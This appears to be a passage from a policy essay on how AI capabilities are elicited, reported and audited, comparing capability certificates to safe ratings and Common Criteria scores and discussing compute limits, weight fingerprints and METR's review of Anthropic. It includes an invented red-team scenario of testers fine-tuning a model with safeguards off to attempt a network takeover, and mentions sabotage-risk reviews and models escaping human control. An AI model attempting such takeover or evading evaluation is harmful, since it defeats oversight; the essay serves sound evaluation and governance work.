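Readers can compare results only if evaluators publish their test conditions, and academic papers often omit them. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. The September 2026 version of the audit covers 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, up from 4,766 papers in an early version.

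Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

Many of those models were already outdated. Gringras and Salahshoor scored models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. This gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it has been growing by about 4 points a year.

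The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date and the audit had to estimate one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may be more careful about choosing current models, so the smaller figure may not hold for the whole field. Gringras and Salahshoor call their measure the "publication elicitation gap", but it mainly reflects the choice of model. It doesn't show how much better the tested models would have done with better elicitation, and the audit didn't rerun any tests.

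The finding that papers omit test details is more robust. A reader who doesn't know the date, the reasoning setting or the tools can't tell whether two papers disagree. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, which they want journals to enforce and funders to require. Completing it would take researchers very little effort, since they must have chosen these settings, or accepted the defaults, to run the test.

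### Unequal access

Outside evaluators may be unable to report some conditions because the developer hasn't disclosed them. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders often get limited information about a model and have no way to verify it. If they don't know whether the developer's own score came from a specially fine-tuned version, they can't tell whether their lower score reflects weaker elicitation or a different model. Developers can also choose which of their runs to publish. Outsiders can check for this only if they keep access to the same checkpoint after the developer has replaced it.

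Evaluators with no access before release have to test the public product, where safeguards can hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. With deeper access, an evaluator can fine-tune the model, or make estimates less noisy by using the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such access could help someone steal the developer's secrets or find weaknesses in its safeguards, but they think technical controls and confidentiality agreements could probably manage these risks.

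Limited time restricts what outside evaluators can attempt, especially now that a single run can last days. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Its twelve runs, with a median of 15.4 hours, couldn't have fitted into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. An evaluator limited to one run at a time would have finished perhaps six, or two with GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 hours a run.

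## Inspections that remain possible

UL, an American product-testing organisation, certifies that its own testers failed to break into a safe within a set time using a set list of tools. This is narrower than certifying that the safe will resist every burglar, which nobody can do. An evaluator could similarly state that its testers failed to elicit a capability from an AI model within a set time using a set list of methods. Inspectors could also measure something fixed, such as the amount of computing used to train the model, or examine how well the developer ran its own tests.

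### Resistance to a stated effort

UL 687, UL's standard for burglary-resistant safes, sorts them into classes (UL, 2009). "TL" stands for tools and the number for minutes, so a TL-15 safe must resist attack for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. Testers attack only the door and front face of these safes. Safes in the toughest class listed, TXTL-60X6, must withstand tools, torches and explosives on all six sides.

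Two testers attack each safe, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. If a drill bit breaks, the clock stops while the testers replace it, according to the retailer Dean Safe. Another retailer, Safe and Vault Store, says the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. Few burglars have those advantages, so a safe that lasts 30 minutes in the test would probably last much longer in a burglary.

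Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, compares attackers on a scale called attack potential. Version 3.1 of its evaluation method gives an attack points for five things:

| Factor | Range of points | Example attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (amateur) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | One expert | 6 |
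| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely held secrets) | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Standard | 0 |

The example attack scores 12, within the "enhanced-basic" band of 10 to 13 points. A product that claims to resist attackers at that level fails if this attack works. If the attack took two months instead of two weeks, it would score 17, and the product could still pass. Governments and companies rely on these certificates even though evaluators can miss an easy attack. As with an AI evaluation, the result depends on how well the evaluators searched.

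A matching statement about an AI model might read like this invented example:

> Over four weeks in November 2026, six professional hackers and four machine-learning engineers tried to get this model to take over a company network without human help. They had the weights, had switched off the model's safeguards, and could fine-tune it and spend $300,000 on computing. The model made 20 attempts on each of ten networks, with up to a billion tokens per attempt, and never succeeded. Before the test, the same team recovered 18 of 20 capabilities that another group had planted in similar models.

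The team can sign this without knowing the best elicitation, because it reports only what they did and what happened. Readers can also draw statistical conclusions from it. No successes in 200 independent attempts means that the average success rate on those networks under the team's final protocol is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Recovering 18 of 20 planted capabilities means that the team's detection probability is at least 72%, at the same confidence. If the chance that the model had the capability was 10% before the test, a search with a 72% detection probability that finds nothing lowers it to about 3%. If the chance was 50%, the same result lowers it only to 22%. Both figures assume that natural capabilities are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are probably harder to find.

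The safe classes also suggest that the statement should specify which methods the testers used. A buyer who knows that testers attacked only the door won't assume that the sides are equally strong. Similarly, if a team has only sent prompts to a model, its certificate shouldn't reassure anyone about what a thief could do by fine-tuning stolen weights.

The best objection is that safes and burglars' tools change slowly, while elicitation methods change within months. Retailers still sell safes under the class names in UL's 2009 bulletin. In March 2026, AISI warned that tests with modest token limits understated models' hacking abilities and might now be missing substantial gains. The certificate above would still be an accurate record of November 2026, but by the following summer it could be a poor guide to what attackers can do.

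The problem is worse because elicitation methods can be copied. A burglar who has learned to open a TL-30 safe still has to drill the next one, with the same noise and the same risk of being interrupted. Ten specialists may need a month to find an elicitation method, but once they publish it as software, an amateur can download it and run it in an afternoon. On the Common Criteria scale, publishing the example attack as a simple script could cut its score from 12 to 1, because only the need for access would still count toward the score.

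The smart card version of the scale handles this by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Evaluators of AI models should do the same when they find a method that works. Reporting that ten people needed four weeks to find the method and that each use costs $50 is much more informative than giving either figure alone. Evaluators who don't find a method can report only the effort they spent searching, because they can't tell how much an undiscovered method would cost to use.

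Even so, a certificate that states how much effort the testing team put into elicitation does work in the limited case Redwood Research described. If the developer still controls the weights, the certificate gives a rule-maker good evidence, for some months, of what attackers weaker than that team could elicit.

### Fixed quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Unlike capability, it has an upper bound that an inspector can calculate. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision developers commonly use for training, so a thousand of them running for 29 days can perform no more than about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of full speed, which is fairly typical of large training runs, they would perform about 10^24. Prompting the model differently after training doesn't change that number. However,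 the inspector has to know about all the chips, and the IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared nuclear plants.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart work, has proposed an international agreement that relies on such numbers. It would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. It would also prohibit using more than 10^23 operations to train a finished model further.

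These limits could fail if developers can make up for less training by using more compute when a model works on a task. Ruiloba Portilla examined this possibility during a fellowship with the MIRI team, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). Using published benchmark results, Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best models in each group needed to reach the same score.

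On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training with a tenth of the compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to compensate. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated one to two orders, which is consistent with both figures.

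Counting tokens probably overstates how much more computing the trade requires, because a smaller model uses less computing per token. Under a common training recipe, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only four or five times as much computing.

Whichever figure is right, a developer who stayed just below MIRI's limit could match the score of a model trained with ten times as much compute, at least on this benchmark. But extra tokens can replace only so much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that they brought smaller and smaller gains in every release period, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. If the 1.4 figure held over three orders of magnitude, a 10^24 model would need about 16,000 times as many tokens to match a 10^27 model, and its score would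 probably level off long before that.

More training also seems to help a model make better use of tokens on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it.

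This is reasonable evidence that inference hasn't made training compute irrelevant, but it isn't conclusive for dangerous capabilities. The models differ in much more than compute, and several of the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. On AISI's hacking challenges, where a model can test its own work over many steps, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit that allows for how much inference can substitute for training compute today may be too loose for later models.

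Training compute doesn't measure improvements in method. Ruiloba Portilla cites evidence that teaching models to reason at length before answering raised their scores on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Researchers can also use a model's long, careful answers as training data for the next one. A rule that counts only training would miss the compute used to produce those answers, unless the rule explicitly included it. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year, partly because newer models are more efficient. A fixed limit of 10^24 operations therefore permits more capable models each year.

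The identity of the weights is even easier to check. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint. An inspector can compare the fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested with that of the model on the developer's servers. This would have removed one of the doubts about o3, whose released version differed from the one OpenAI first announced. But the comparison shows only whether the files are identical, not how much the models differ. Compressing the weights to save memory, for example, changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

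Only part of security can be inspected directly. An inspector can count the people with permission to copy the weights and check whether the connection out of the building is fast enough to transmit the weights within a day. An inspector cannot check in the same way whether a skilled thief could get past the defences. Testers can hire hackers to try, but if the hackers fail, they have shown only that the defences withstood a specified level of effort.

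Inspections of training compute measure real facts and are worth doing, especially as a reason to look more closely at particular models. But they don't avoid the uncertainty of capability tests, because using them to judge danger means assuming that a certain amount of compute goes with a certain level of danger. Checking that assumption requires testing models trained with different amounts of compute, and the results of those tests depend on elicitation.

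### The developer's own evidence

Company auditors spend much of their time examining a firm's controls. They check, for example, whether the employee who approves payments can also send them. An outside evaluator could examine a developer's testing in the same way, looking at which scaffolds the staff tried, when they stopped testing, and which results they left out of the public report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's research. It shows what an outsider can learn from a developer's internal evidence and how much of that evidence the public gets to see, although it isn't an audit of elicitation.

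METR's review of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to them.

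METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

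Elicitation may have affected even this measurement. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, one explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, the speed-up would be 1.9. But if poor elicitation had made the October 2025 score 3 points too low, the true rises would be about 12 and 16 points a year, and the speed-up only about 1.35. Weaknesses in a developer's tests also affect any audit based on the developer's records.

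The access still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report that no test of the released models could have shown. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

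METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a survey about use of the model. Reviewers can therefore reject a weak argument without running a better test themselves.

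The public has much less evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, that material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

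Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already described information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. It presented outside evaluators with employee-like access as a way to give the public informed conclusions without releasing everything. That is a fair argument, and company auditors also see papers that shareholders don't. If Anthropic's methods would speed up its rivals, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was assessing.

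But shareholders have other reasons to trust an auditor. The law usually gives auditors a right to see the books, and accounting standards define a correct entry. METR had neither. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and before METR had reached a conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

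Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, because developers don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Redactions make these gaps harder to fix, because researchers can't develop better standards from evidence they aren't allowed to see.

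Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers thought the process was a real improvement on earlier scrutiny, but said it wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Even an honest developer couldn't tell an auditor the full extent of a model's capabilities, because nobody inside the company knows the best way to elicit them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Auditing the developer is still useful because its staff have better information than outsiders, but it doesn't solve the elicitation problem.

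An auditor could still establish how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's capabilities, which is needed for a certificate that states that effort. The auditor could draw a random sample from the developer's log of test runs and check it against the stored transcripts, token counts and scores. The sample can't reveal unlogged runs, so the auditor would also compare the log with the developer's computing bills.

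Software can make some of the developer's choices easier to check. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or has settled. It records each decision to stop and the reason. It requires more data when a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the test is meant to find. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. But optstop only determines when a test has been repeated enough, so a very precise estimate can still come from a poor scaffold.

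The auditor could look for poor elicitation by comparing the developer's safety tests with its work on products. Engineers preparing a launch have a strong incentive to get the best performance out of a model. If they gave it 64 subagents and a billion tokens, while the safety team gave it one agent and 10 million tokens, the auditor would have good grounds to reject the safety test, even without knowing what the model can do.
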